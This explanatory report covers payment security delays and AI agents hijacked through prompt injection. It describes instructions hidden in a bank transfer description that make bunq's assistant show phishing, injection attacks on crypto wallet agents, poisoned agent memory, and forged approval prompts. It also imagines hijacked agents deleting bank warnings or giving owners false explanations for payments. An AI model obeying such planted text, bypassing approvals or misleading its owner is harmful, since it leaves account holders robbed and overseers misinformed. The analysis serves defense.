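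Some banks are restricting AI agents' access to accounts. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still let certain services read their account information (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents.

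Security was not the banks' only concern. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would cost the banks money even if every agent worked perfectly, so the restrictions are weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Citi (2026) added a section on third-party agents to its online user agreement in November. If a customer gives such an agent her login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it conflicts with her instructions. The customer is responsible for monitoring the agent, and the bank has no duty to investigate. The agreement makes an exception where the law provides otherwise.

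The terms also cover leaked logins. Suppose a woman gives an agent her Citi login to pay her electricity bill. A criminal hacks the company that runs the agent, copies her login and empties her account. This is an ordinary account takeover, but under the new terms Citi would treat the payments as her own unless the law prevented it.

Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The bank may also block such tools.

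Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human helpers. The version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had appointed to use their accounts, including unwanted transactions, unless the law provided otherwise. A customer could end that person's authority by telling the bank, but the change took effect only after the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act. The bank's reaction time is therefore part of R.

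It is unclear how far these terms would hold up in a dispute. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with human helpers in mind, and a court might compare a hijacked agent either to a helper who abuses the customer's trust or to a tool used by a thief. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

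The terms also affect who has a reason to pay for delays. A bank that can treat an agent's payment as the customer's own has little to gain from holding it, unlike a British bank that has to refund scam victims. The customer has more to gain, because she may not get a refund.

### The €0.02 transfer

Attackers can also target a bank's own assistant. Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of this assistant by their security company, Blue41.

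The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and wrote instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description with the other data and followed the instructions. It displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from bunq to confirm the customer's identity. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions, which makes it more convincing than most phishing emails.

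Bunq had filters against malicious text, but the testers got past them with wording that resembled ordinary transaction data. The bank has since fixed the weakness. Blue41 discussed remedies with the bank, including keeping unnecessary transaction fields away from the assistant and restricting the links it can show.

Blue41 sells protection against attacks like this, so it has an interest in publicising them. The test was a controlled demonstration in which the assistant did not move any money. A criminal using the same trick would still have needed the customer to hand over her details. He would then probably have logged in from his own phone, and a waiting period for new devices, like Singapore's 12-hour one, could have given her time to stop him.

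### Twenty episodes with wallet agents

An agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet can lose money directly. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each attempt the same ten tasks with a test wallet, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained an attacker's instructions. The agents could only propose transactions, which a separate program, the guard, checked before signing.

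| Planted attack | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with the attacker's address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Offer of free coins that gives the attacker access to the wallet's coins | Declined | Tried to accept, but a safety filter blocked it |
| Advertisement for a fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Post asking for a transfer of ownership | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter blocked it |
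| Fake bridge, a service for moving coins between networks | Proposed a deposit, which the guard refused | Proposed a deposit, which the guard refused |
| Extra "fee" demanded by a price tool | Traded without paying it | Declined the whole task |

None of the 12 attacks succeeded. The models resisted eight, a safety filter in the software running the agent stopped two more, and the guard stopped the last two. Opus failed to resist one of its six attacks, and Haiku failed to resist three of its six.

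Twelve attacks are too few to give a reliable rate. The agents also knew they were in a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. In the larger tests described earlier, which used different attacks, success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model in one test to an average of 19.6 per cent in another.

Even the lowest of these rates adds up. If each malicious text succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n texts succeeds is

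1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.5 per cent, an agent that reads 100 malicious texts has a 39 per cent chance of obeying at least one.

The fake bridge fooled both models because a deposit into it looks the same as a deposit into a real one. A delay might not help much here. A user who asked her agent to move coins through a bridge and then gets a notice of a bridge deposit for the right amount has no obvious reason to cancel it. She would have to learn during the wait that the bridge was fake, perhaps from an earlier victim.

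### The thief, the deceived payer and the hijacked agent

The fake bridge is an exception. In most cases, a hijacked agent does something that its owner would immediately recognise as wrong if she saw it. The table compares it with the two kinds of fraud that banks already know:

| | Thief in an account takeover | Payer in an authorised scam | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Stolen from the owner | Her own | Her own, which she let the agent use |
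| Device or session | Often new | Her usual one | One she opened or allowed |
| Password and recovery details | Often changed | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Whether the owner knows about the payment | No | Yes | No |
| Whether she objects when told | Yes | Only if she stops believing the scammer | Yes, if she realises she did not ask for it |
| How quickly the money can leave | Minutes | Minutes to months | Seconds |

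Most of the signs that banks use to detect account takeover are missing when an agent is hijacked. The agent doesn't need to change the password, which would trigger an exchange's withdrawal lock, or move the owner's phone number to another SIM card, which the Mozambican banks check for. If it works in the owner's own browser, it also doesn't trigger Singapore's waiting period for new devices.

An agent that runs on its provider's computers may look like a new device when it first logs in. But any delay this triggers happens when the owner sets up the agent, before anyone has hijacked it. If an attacker sends it a malicious email three months later, the bank sees a familiar device.

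Delays that depend on the payment itself still work. Gemini's waiting period for new addresses and Singapore's hold on rapid withdrawals apply whether the request comes from the owner, a thief or an agent.

Attackers also benefit from the agent's speed. A hijacked agent could read a malicious email at three in the morning and send a payment ten seconds later, before any owner could respond. A hold on the payment gives the owner time to stop it, however quickly the agent acts.

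The owner's attitude is the most encouraging part of the comparison. Nobody has deceived the owner of a hijacked agent, so the bank only has to reach her and doesn't have to convince her that she is being scammed.

But she also has to recognise the payment as unwanted, which gets harder the more she uses her agent. Someone who makes two transfers a month will probably notice a third. If her agent makes 40 purchases a month, she may see a notice of an $86 payment to an office supplier and assume it is for printer paper. N then lasts until she checks, which might not be until the end of the month.

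She might ask the agent what the payment was for. If the agent is still following the attacker's instructions, it could give her a plausible explanation, much as bunq's assistant presented a phishing message as a request from the bank. If she believes it, she is in the same position as a deceived payer and may let the hold run out.

Cancelling the payment may not end the attack either. The malicious email is still in her inbox, and the agent could read and obey it again the next morning. She needs to disconnect the agent until she has found the cause. If she gave it her password, she should change that too.

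### The safeguards now in use

The simplest restriction is read-only access, which lets the agent see the balance but not make a payment. Most banks allow it or are moving towards allowing it, according to Mills, and budgeting apps have long worked this way. The restriction fails if the customer has also given the agent her password.

Albu reports that Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account. Citi may phone a customer or ask for a code before making an online transfer. These are confirmation prompts, and an agent with access to the customer's messages might be able to supply the code itself.

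Some safeguards are built into the agents. In its 2025 article on prompt injection, OpenAI explained that its agent asks for confirmation before steps such as purchases. On sensitive sites, it can also require the user to keep the page open and watch, and it pauses if she switches to something else. Supervision brings N close to zero as long as she pays attention, but it takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save her.

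Spending caps limit an attacker's gains even when nobody is watching. Ghosh tested a cap of $5,000 per session against a scripted attack that made 20 to 30 bad trades. Each trade lost about 1.8 per cent, too little for the guard to refuse any single trade. The attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800 without protection, and between $4,530 and $4,760 with the cap in the nine of ten cases where any trades went through.

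A cap limits the loss in each period, but the total depends on how long the owner takes to notice. Suppose her agent can spend $200 a day without her approval. If an attacker hijacks it on Monday morning and she finds out on Saturday evening, she can lose $1,200. A delay could have prevented the loss, but only if she had responded in time.

Caps can also block legitimate transactions. When Ghosh ran 200 ordinary transactions in five sessions, the cap blocked nine because trading fees and small price losses had gradually used it up.

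An allowlist has a similar drawback. In Ghosh's scripted tests, a fixed allowlist prevented 100 of 140 attacks but refused 20 of 120 honest requests, some because they involved an honest trading pool that was not on the list. An exchange that delays withdrawals to new addresses is less restrictive, since an honest customer can use the address after the wait.

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system that gives an AI agent a token, a code that stands in for the customer's card number. The customer can limit what the agent may buy with the token. These limits contain the damage from a hijacked agent, but they do not delay purchases that fall within them.

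None of these safeguards includes a true waiting period. Any delay already on the account, such as Singapore's hold or Gemini's address delay, still applies to an agent's payments. But those delays were designed to stop thieves and protect deceived customers, and many accounts have no such delay.

A delay can give an attacker time to tamper with some cryptocurrency transactions after they pass a security check. Many of these transactions go through a smart contract, a program on the network that handles the coins, and whoever controls the contract can sometimes change its code. In one of Ghosh's scripted attacks, a harmless contract passed the security check, but before the transaction went through, the attacker replaced it with one that steals coins.

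Ghosh also asked an AI reviewer to judge five of these attacks, and it stopped three. When the reviewer could also see a simulation of each transaction, it approved all five, because the simulation had run before the attacker changed the code. A human owner could make the same mistake. If she reviews a transaction at noon and it takes effect at noon the next day, the attacker has 24 hours to change the code.

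Ghosh's guard deals with this by attaching conditions to the transaction, such as the minimum amount that must arrive. The wallet checks them at the moment of payment and cancels the transaction if any fails. Ghosh tested 50 scenarios in which the attacker changed something after the first check, and the attacker gained nothing in any of them. A hold on this kind of transaction therefore needs a second check when the hold ends. An ordinary bank transfer doesn't have this weakness, because the account number stays the same during the wait.

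### Harm that a wait cannot prevent

A hijacked agent with read-only access can still send a customer's balance and statements to the attacker, and a hold on payments does not prevent this.

An email provider could delay the agent's outgoing messages by an hour, but an agent with a browser can leak information without sending a message. An attacker could use hidden text to make the agent open a web address that contains the customer's account number. The attacker controls that website, so he can read the number in its record of visits. To give the customer time to object, the agent's software would have to delay every page the agent opened, which would make the agent useless for browsing.

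Some purchases are just as hard to undo. Suppose a hijacked agent buys a $100 gift card from a shop that its owner often uses, and emails the code to the attacker. The payee is familiar and the amount is ordinary, so a hold on new payees or large payments would not apply. By the time the owner sees the purchase, the attacker has probably spent the balance.

An attacker could also make an agent trade at absurd prices, as in the 2018 Binance attack. A one-hour wait on every trade would give the owner time to object, but honest customers would then trade at prices an hour out of date.

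Delaying an agent's actions doesn't help when the agent gives bad advice and its owner acts on it. In OpenAI's example, text hidden in a listing causes the agent to recommend the wrong apartment. If the user signs the lease and pays the deposit herself, she is the payer in an authorised payment scam, and a hold on the deposit would help only if it led her to doubt her own agent.

The owner can prevent some of this harm by giving the agent less access. An agent that books flights needs a way to pay for them, but it doesn't need to read her bank statements.

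## How attackers adapt to delays

Some criminals look for a way around a security delay once they learn how it works. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) quotes a British payment firm that expects fraudsters to react to a new control "within a couple of days". (APP, or authorised push payment, is the British term for the transfers in authorised scams.) The evaluation also cites Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller (2025), who studied 1.19 million posts on underground cybercrime forums and found that members talked more about getting around anti-fraud technology when companies introduced it.

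Each response defeats a different part of the delay:

| Response | How it defeats the delay |
|---|---|
| Wait until the owner is asleep or away | N + R becomes longer than D |
| Add a payee or address long before using it | D runs out before the owner sees anything alarming |
| Keep payments small, or use an action the rule does not cover | The trigger never fires, so D is zero |
| Coach the owner through the wait | The owner knows about the payment but doesn't object |

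### Waiting until nobody can respond

The gang who tied up phone-shop staff until the safe opened simply waited out the delay. An account thief can do the same with less risk by requesting a transfer just before the owner goes to bed or on holiday. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because banks and exchanges rarely publish the times of fraudulent requests, but the tactic takes so little effort that a bank should plan for it anyway.

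One defense is to make the delay longer than the owner's usual absences. A 24-hour hold includes the owner's waking hours no matter when the thief starts it. Britain counts its longer holds in business days, so weekends don't reduce the time a bank has to investigate.

Another defense is to require something when the delay ends that a thief can't get by waiting. Apple requires a second face or fingerprint scan, but it has released no figures on losses. India's draft rule would cancel the payment if the trusted person doesn't approve it.

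### Preparing early

A delay on new payees protects the account owner only while the payee is new. In *Combating romance fraud* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms and found that fraudsters often began by asking for small payments. Once a firm regarded the payee as trusted, it was less likely to question later payments. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average in 2025, the most for any type of authorised scam that UK Finance records.

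Suppose a bank holds the first payment to a new payee for 24 hours. On 1 March a scammer asks a woman for £20 towards his phone bill, and the money leaves the next day. On 1 April he asks for £5,000. He is no longer a new payee, so the bank sends the money immediately and she has no time to reconsider.

The attackers who hit Binance customers in 2018 also prepared early, by creating trading keys before they needed them.

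A bank can reduce this problem by starting a new hold when a payment is much larger than anything the customer has sent that payee before. The FCA lists sudden increases in value among the signs that firms missed. In one case, a victim made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000, or about £180 per payment, and the firm did not notice the pattern.

Some firms now limit new payees and daily transfers for customers who have already been defrauded. In 15 per cent of the cases, the victim had fallen for an earlier fraud at the same firm, so these customers are a sensible group to protect. The review does not measure how much money the limits saved.

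### Staying below the threshold

If a bank holds only payments above a certain amount, a scammer can ask for several smaller ones. British figures are consistent with this. The table divides UK Finance's totals by the number of cases and payments:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authorised scams, payments per case | 1.85 | 2.09 |
| All authorised scams, average payment | £1,130 | £1,110 |
| All authorised scams, average loss per case | £2,090 | £2,320 |
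| Advance-fee scams, payments per case | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Advance-fee scams, average payment | £870 | £700 |
| Advance-fee scams, average loss per case | £2,020 | £2,430 |

In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a fee or deposit for something that never arrives, such as an inheritance or a holiday rental. Victims made smaller payments in 2025 but lost more in total. Fraudsters may have split the payments to avoid checks, and Frontier Economics found some evidence of more payments per scam. But UK Finance attributes the growth in these scams to fake deposits for cars and holiday homes, so a change in what fraudsters pretended to sell could also explain the pattern.

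Banks can respond by adding payments together. Singapore's 24-hour hold is based on the total that leaves an account in a day, so ten small transfers count the same as one large one. A bank can also count the number of payments. The FCA describes a victim who tried to send five fairly small payments to the same new payee in one day. The firm's monitoring system stopped the last two for staff to review, which prevented further losses but didn't recover the first three.

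### Moving to payments the rule does not cover

Britain's longer holds and its refund rule both began in October 2024. Neither covers international transfers, and losses from scams that used them then rose sharply:

| Type of payment | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International transfers by consumers, estimated losses | £21 million | £60 million |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, estimated losses | £59 million | £153 million |
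| Transfers between accounts at the same bank, number of scam payments | 1,646 | 17,959 |

The first two rows are estimates by Frontier Economics, and the third comes from UK Finance. Losses from international scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, which makes it more likely that the new rules pushed some fraud abroad. Cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the rules, and they fell slightly after October 2024 while the number of claims kept rising. The refund rule excludes the last two types of payment, but the power to hold suspicious payments does not exempt them in the same way. The shift may therefore have more to do with which payments banks had to refund than with which ones they could hold.

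Scammers also persuade victims to approve card payments, which the refund rule doesn't cover. The power to hold payments also excludes card payments that the payee initiates. Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* reports that the financial ombudsman received 3,653 complaints about authorised card payments in 2025 from customers of the firms in the consumer group's analysis, and upheld an average of 27 per cent. A single year's count can't show whether the problem is growing.

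Banks have added more checks to international and cryptocurrency payments, according to Frontier Economics, but international losses were still rising in 2025. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the refund rule, plans a formal consultation on its scam policies in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). In the meantime, if a bank stops a domestic transfer, the scammer can still ask the victim to send the money abroad.

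### Coaching the owner

In 42 per cent of the cases the FCA reviewed, the victim hid the real purpose of a payment when the firm asked about it, often under the fraudster's influence. One victim supplied fabricated documents. Another made 15 international payments totalling £190,000 at a branch and claimed to be buying property in their country of origin. Staff didn't ask for paperwork or question why the money was going to accounts in several names.

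The FCA looked only at frauds that had succeeded, so 42 per cent is probably higher than the share among all customers banks question. The figure still shows that a hold can fail even when a bank speaks to the victim in time.

Some firms trained staff to question these explanations more closely. In one case, an employee sent a customer real examples of romance scams and phoned again later. By then the customer had become suspicious, and the firm prevented further losses. Another firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. Repeated contact takes far more work than displaying a warning, and it can still fail. Staff at one firm spoke four times to a victim who was sending cryptocurrency to a supposed soldier in Iraq, and the payments continued.

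British banks can also call the police to a branch under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. UK Finance says the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the company wanted £15,000 more. Staff called the police, who arrested the roofers waiting outside in a van. But firms told the FCA that some victims still believe the fraudster even after talking to an officer.

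Warnings seem to work better against scammers who impersonate the police or a bank. UK Finance recorded 29,406 such cases in 2021 and 6,016 in 2025, and it thinks advertising and warnings during payment probably helped. Most of this fall came before the longer holds. Over the same period, losses to investment scams rose from £171.7 million to £221.5 million. A warning that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account" contradicts an impersonator's story. It is harder to write a general warning that contradicts a scammer who has spent months building a relationship.

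### What a hijacked agent can copy

A hijacked agent could use all of these methods, and some would be easier for it than for a human scammer.

An agent doesn't get bored or risk arrest while it waits. It may also keep an attacker's instructions for later, because many agents store notes, summaries and unfinished tasks between sessions, and text from a malicious email or web page can end up among them. *Long-Lived Agents*, from the security auditing company Zealynx, warns that a note planted on Monday could lead to a harmful command on Thursday, perhaps during a scheduled task when nobody is watching. Summaries make this harder to detect because they can omit who wrote the original text, so a line from a stranger's email may look like an instruction from the owner.

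Zealynx, which sells audits for this problem, describes how such attacks could work but doesn't count real ones. The risk still follows from how these agents are built. An agent that trusts its stored notes could add an attacker's account as a payee weeks before paying it. By then the waiting period would be over, and the owner might have forgotten the bank's message about the new payee.

Old approvals create a similar problem. Suppose a woman tells her agent in May that it can pay her suppliers without asking. If an attacker adds a false supplier to the agent's notes in July, the agent may treat her approval as covering that supplier too. An approval that names each payee and expires after a month would prevent this, though she would have to keep renewing it.

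Splitting payments also takes an agent almost no effort. A human scammer has to persuade the victim to make each transfer, and every request gives the victim another chance to become suspicious. Errico (2026) writes in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that agents can carry out hundreds of actions a minute. If a bank held every payment above $500, a hijacked agent could send $19,600 in 40 payments of $490 without triggering a hold. If the bank instead held any payment that brought the day's total above $500, only the first $490 would leave that day.

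As with a daily spending cap, the agent could still take $490 a day until the owner noticed. A monthly total would catch this sooner but would also hold more of her ordinary purchases.

Errico adds that actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email, but doing both in that order could leak the file. A rule that checks each action separately would allow both.

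A hijacked agent can also give its owner an innocent explanation for a payment, and unlike a romance scammer it doesn't need months to earn the owner's trust. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, so that the user approved a different action from the one shown. No one knows how often owners would believe a hijacked agent over their bank.

A hijack that depends on planted text may not last, however. The owner may clear the agent's memory, the developer may release a more resistant model, or the agent may simply ignore the text the next time it reads it. If the instruction has a 10 per cent chance of being lost each day, the chance that it survives for D days is

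0.9ᴰ,

which is 48 per cent after a week and 4 per cent after a month.

This helps only if the agent has to act again after the wait. If the bank releases a held payment automatically, the agent could forget the attacker's instructions a minute after requesting the payment, and the money would still leave. If the bank required a second request after the delay, as Revolut does with its customers, the hijack would have to last the whole time. The agent's developer could strengthen this protection by having a fresh copy of the agent make the second request, using the owner's original instructions but without access to the stored notes.

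### Whether delays only train better attackers

Critics of delays argue that criminals adapt to them. Tunic Pay, a fraud-prevention company, commissioned a survey of 2,000 British adults and concluded that about two-thirds of customers ignore scam warnings. "Slowing payments doesn't mean slowing fraud," its officials said, according to The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay Opinium shows banks scam warnings fail to stop*. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the FCA's cases of coached victims support part of it.

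The objection is not decisive, because a delay can reduce losses without making theft impossible. It can make theft slower, rarer or less profitable.

The best British evidence comes from Frontier Economics, which compared the year starting in October 2024 with 2023 and found that the value of scams over Britain's main instant payment system had fallen by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. For 2025, UK Finance reported a rise in losses from payments that victims authorised, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Many of its 2025 cases therefore began earlier, especially investment scams, which can take more than a year to come to light. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date, which better measures the effect of new rules, although it could not yet judge investment scams.

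Consumers' losses from international scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Even if the new rules had caused all of that increase, it would offset only about half of the £73 million fall, a share similar to the displacement of bank robberies in Italy. The comparison between the rise and the fall is rough because the international figures use the date of the claim, and it leaves out card scams and some cryptocurrency scams.

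Frontier Economics evaluated the refund rule, and holds were only one of the controls that banks strengthened in response. One firm introduced holds for riskier payments along with better monitoring and clearer warnings, and reported losses around 50 per cent below its forecast, but this doesn't show how much the holds contributed. All the firms came under the rule at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. The rule may have given those firms the strongest reason to improve, but unusually high rates often fall anyway. The evidence supports stronger controls as a package and shows that criminals did not fully offset them by committing fraud elsewhere.

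A simple calculation shows how a delay can discourage a scammer who still sometimes succeeds. Let p be his chance of success, v the amount he steals, c the cost of an attempt and t the number of days it takes. His average daily income is

(p × v − c) / t.

In an invented example, a scammer steals £2,000 in half of his attempts, and each attempt costs him £100 and takes a day. He earns an average of £900 a day. If a hold cuts his success rate to one in five and he has to coach each victim for three days, his average falls to £100 a day, even if he has become a more skilful scammer.

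The calculation is less encouraging for hijacked agents. An attacker can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it, so each attempt costs him almost nothing. During the wait, he doesn't have to coach anyone and can attack other agents. A hold that cuts his success rate from one half to one fifth prevents 60 per cent of the losses but leaves the attack profitable. Delays are therefore more likely to protect individual owners than to make attackers give up.

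However, attacking many agents at once also makes the attacker easier to catch. Suppose hidden text causes 100 agents to send money to the same account, and each owner has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing during a 24-hour hold. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰,

or about 99 per cent. If her bank investigates the account and stops every payment to it that is still on hold, one alert customer can protect many others. Without the hold, most of the money could be gone before she complained.

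This works only if banks connect the payments. In the FCA's review, several firms blocked payments to accounts they had confirmed as fraudulent, but a block at one bank doesn't protect customers of another unless the banks share the information. An attacker could also use a different account for each victim, but that would raise his costs, since he would need many mule accounts and banks look for them. UK Finance's members disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025. With cryptocurrency, he could create a new address for every agent at almost no cost.

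## Keeping warnings and the cancel button out of the attacker's reach

A bank customer can stop a theft during a hold only if the warning reaches her. If only the attacker receives it, the hold just postpones the theft.

In October 2025 Microsoft described a group of thieves who broke into the email accounts of university employees in the United States, and from there into Workday, a service that employers use to manage staff records and pay. The thieves redirected employees' salaries to their own bank accounts. Workday sends an email when payment details change, but the thieves had set up the mailboxes to delete these warnings automatically.

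A new bank account receives no pay until the next payday, so these employees already had a delay. If a thief changes the details on the 5th and payday is the 28th, D is 23 days, more than three times Gemini's wait for a new address. But victims may not notice until their pay fails to arrive, as Mississippi State University warned. N is then at least 23 days, so even this long delay doesn't stop the theft. A Workday spokesperson told The Record that the company encourages employers to add extra steps to payroll changes.

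### Other ways to lose a warning

An attacker can also bury a warning under junk mail. He signs the victim up for hundreds or thousands of newsletters and accounts, so the confirmation emails arrive with the bank's alert. Reports of such floods were increasing in early 2026, according to *Week 6* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre.

In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) measured 24 email floods against employees of European companies in late 2024. The average flood contained 1,957 emails and arrived at about 1,500 an hour, whereas the victims normally received fewer than ten an hour. The emails came from real shops and newsletters, so little marked them as spam. At one company they examined closely, more than 70 per cent would have reached the inbox. Half of the floods came on a Friday, when a victim might put off the clean-up until after the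 weekend.

Wüest works for the email security company that supplied the data. Not every flood hides a theft. The two victims at that company reported no trouble with their accounts, and the researchers suspect the attackers had planned a fake support call. In a 2024 case, though, a victim searched through the junk and found a receipt for an iPhone that someone else had bought with the victim's card.

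A flood of emails is easier to notice than a mailbox that silently deletes warnings. The NCSC advises victims not to delete everything at once, but to search for words such as "password" and "payment" and to check their bank accounts directly.

Attackers can also replace an account's contact details so that later warnings go to them. The salary thieves registered their own phone numbers to approve logins. A SIM swap diverts text messages even if the number on the account stays the same.

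### How quickly hijackers and owners act

The best figures on the race between hijackers and account owners are more than a decade old. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) used Google's records from 2011 to 2014 to study criminals who exploited stolen accounts by hand. Such hijackings were rare, at about nine a day per million active users.

To measure the criminals' speed, the researchers entered login details for 200 decoy accounts into 200 phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20 per cent of the accounts within 30 minutes and half within seven hours. Once inside a real account, they took three minutes on average to decide whether it was worth exploiting, mainly by searching the mail for financial information. If it was, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from it.

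Owners were much slower. The researchers examined 5,000 accounts that owners had recovered in November 2012. In 22 per cent of cases the owner began the recovery process within an hour of Google's system flagging the account, and in half within 13 hours. These figures exclude any time before the flag, the time needed to complete the recovery, and owners who never got their accounts back, so N + R was probably longer than 13 hours for a typical victim.

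The hijackers also tried to keep owners out. The study compared 600 accounts hijacked in October 2011 with 575 from November 2012:

| What hijackers did | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed recovery details, such as the phone number or backup email | 60% | 21% |
| Deleted the owner's mail, in cases where they changed the password | 46% | 1.6% |

Bursztein and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in Google's recovery process, which began letting owners restore deleted mail, contacts and settings, so criminals gave up tactics that no longer gained them much. Some still diverted mail covertly. In the 2012 sample, 15 per cent of the accounts had a rule that forwarded mail to the hijacker.

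*Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people act on a warning once they have it. In the experiment, 229 Americans created accounts for what they thought was a psychological test. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they had not made. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of people said they had read their notice immediately, and most of the others said they had read it within a few hours. But only 26 of the 119, or 22 per cent, changed their password in the two days they had to react.

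The account was worth little, and seven people said this was why they did nothing. A warning about a $5,000 payment would probably get a much better response. But the result shows that people can open a warning email and still not notice the attack. Some people did not understand the message, and others thought the warning itself looked suspicious.

The share of thefts that a delay stops is roughly

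a × r × t,

where a is the share of warnings that reach the owner, r is the share of those owners who act, and t is the share of those who act in time. Suppose a is 90 per cent, r is 50 per cent and t is 60 per cent. The delay then stops 27 per cent of thefts. A longer delay that raises t to 90 per cent stops about 40 per cent, but no delay, however long, can stop more than 45 per cent unless more warnings arrive or more owners act on them.

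### Old addresses and several channels

When someone changes the phone number or email address on an account, the provider should send a warning to the new one and, as Microsoft does, to the old one.

The provider should also keep sending warnings to the old address for a while after a change. Suppose a thief replaces a woman's email address at her bank on Monday and requests a transfer on Friday. If the bank writes to both addresses for 30 days, she hears about the transfer and not just the address change. The thief could wait out the 30 days, but that would give her a month to respond to the first warning.

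Several channels are safer than one. If three channels fail independently with probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, the chance that all of them fail is

f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

If three warnings fail independently, at invented rates of 30, 20 and 25 per cent, the chance that all three fail is 1.5 per cent. But emails, texts and app notices often arrive on the same phone, so all three fail together if a thief has it.

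Extra channels make warnings harder to block but can make approvals easier to forge. A thief has to block both email and text to stop a warning sent by both, but needs to control only one of them if the customer can approve a payment by either.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services to let each customer register at least two addresses for notices. When someone recovers an account, the service must send a notice to every registered address except postal ones. It must also send a letter if the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code. Without the letter, a thief with access to the customer's email could take the code from the inbox and then delete the notice. A letter takes days to arrive, so it helps only if the security delay is long.

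NIST's guidelines allow services to send notices and recovery codes by email, but not to use email as the separate channel that confirms a login. NIST reasons that a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox, and that attackers can intercept or reroute messages. Email warnings are therefore useful, but services should also send warnings through other channels.

Backup addresses also go out of date. Bursztein and colleagues estimated that 7 per cent of Google users' backup email addresses had expired and become available to new owners. A warning sent there could reach a stranger, or a hijacker who had registered the address to receive it. Google encouraged users to verify their backup addresses and reminded them to keep the addresses up to date.

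### Cancelling without a login

A warning that tells the owner to log in and cancel is useless if the thief has changed her password. A link that cancels the action without a login, like the freeze link in Coinbase's emails, avoids this problem and keeps R short.

Anyone who can read the email, including a jealous ex-partner, could use the link. But they could only block a payment, which the user could request again. It makes sense to make stopping easy, as Apple does with Lost Mode. NIST similarly lets customers report a compromised credential with a single proof of identity, such as a password, even if they normally need two to log in.

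The cancel link in the email must not let anyone approve the payment or shorten the wait, so that a thief who reads the email gains nothing from it. Some mail filters open links automatically to check them, so the link should lead to a page with a cancel button instead of cancelling at once.

Markert and colleagues collected 72 real login warnings and found that 66 per cent recommended changing the password, while only 9 per cent had a button for reporting the login.

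Fraudsters also send fake warnings with links, so a careful customer may not trust a real warning. A bank could promise that its cancel page never asks for a password, so customers would know that any cancel page asking for one is fake. The warning could also tell them to call the number printed on their bank card, which a fraudster cannot change.

### When an agent manages the inbox

A hijacked agent that manages its owner's email can delete warnings, as the salary thieves' mail rules did. An agent that is working properly can also hide a warning by accident. If the owner reads only the agent's morning summary, which mentions "two messages from your bank", N lasts until she opens the original messages.

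Email providers could reduce this risk by denying agents permission to delete security notices or create mail rules. They could also use ordinary software to copy those notices to the owner's phone, since hidden text in an email could not make such software skip one.

Emailed codes have the same weakness. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with mailbox access could often use the codes to complete the approval themselves.

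Which channels are independent depends on what the attacker controls:

| Warning sent by | Thief with her email password | Thief with her phone number | Hijacked agent with her inbox | Hijacked agent that controls her phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Can block it | Cannot, unless he uses the number to reset her email password | Can block it | Can block it |
| Text message | Cannot | Can block it | Cannot, unless her texts also go to a computer it controls | Can block it |
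| Bank's app on her phone | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Can block it |
| Call to a relative she named earlier | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

The warning and the cancel button are both best placed on a device the agent cannot control. If the agent works on the user's laptop, the device could be her phone. If it also works on her phone, she needs another device or another person.

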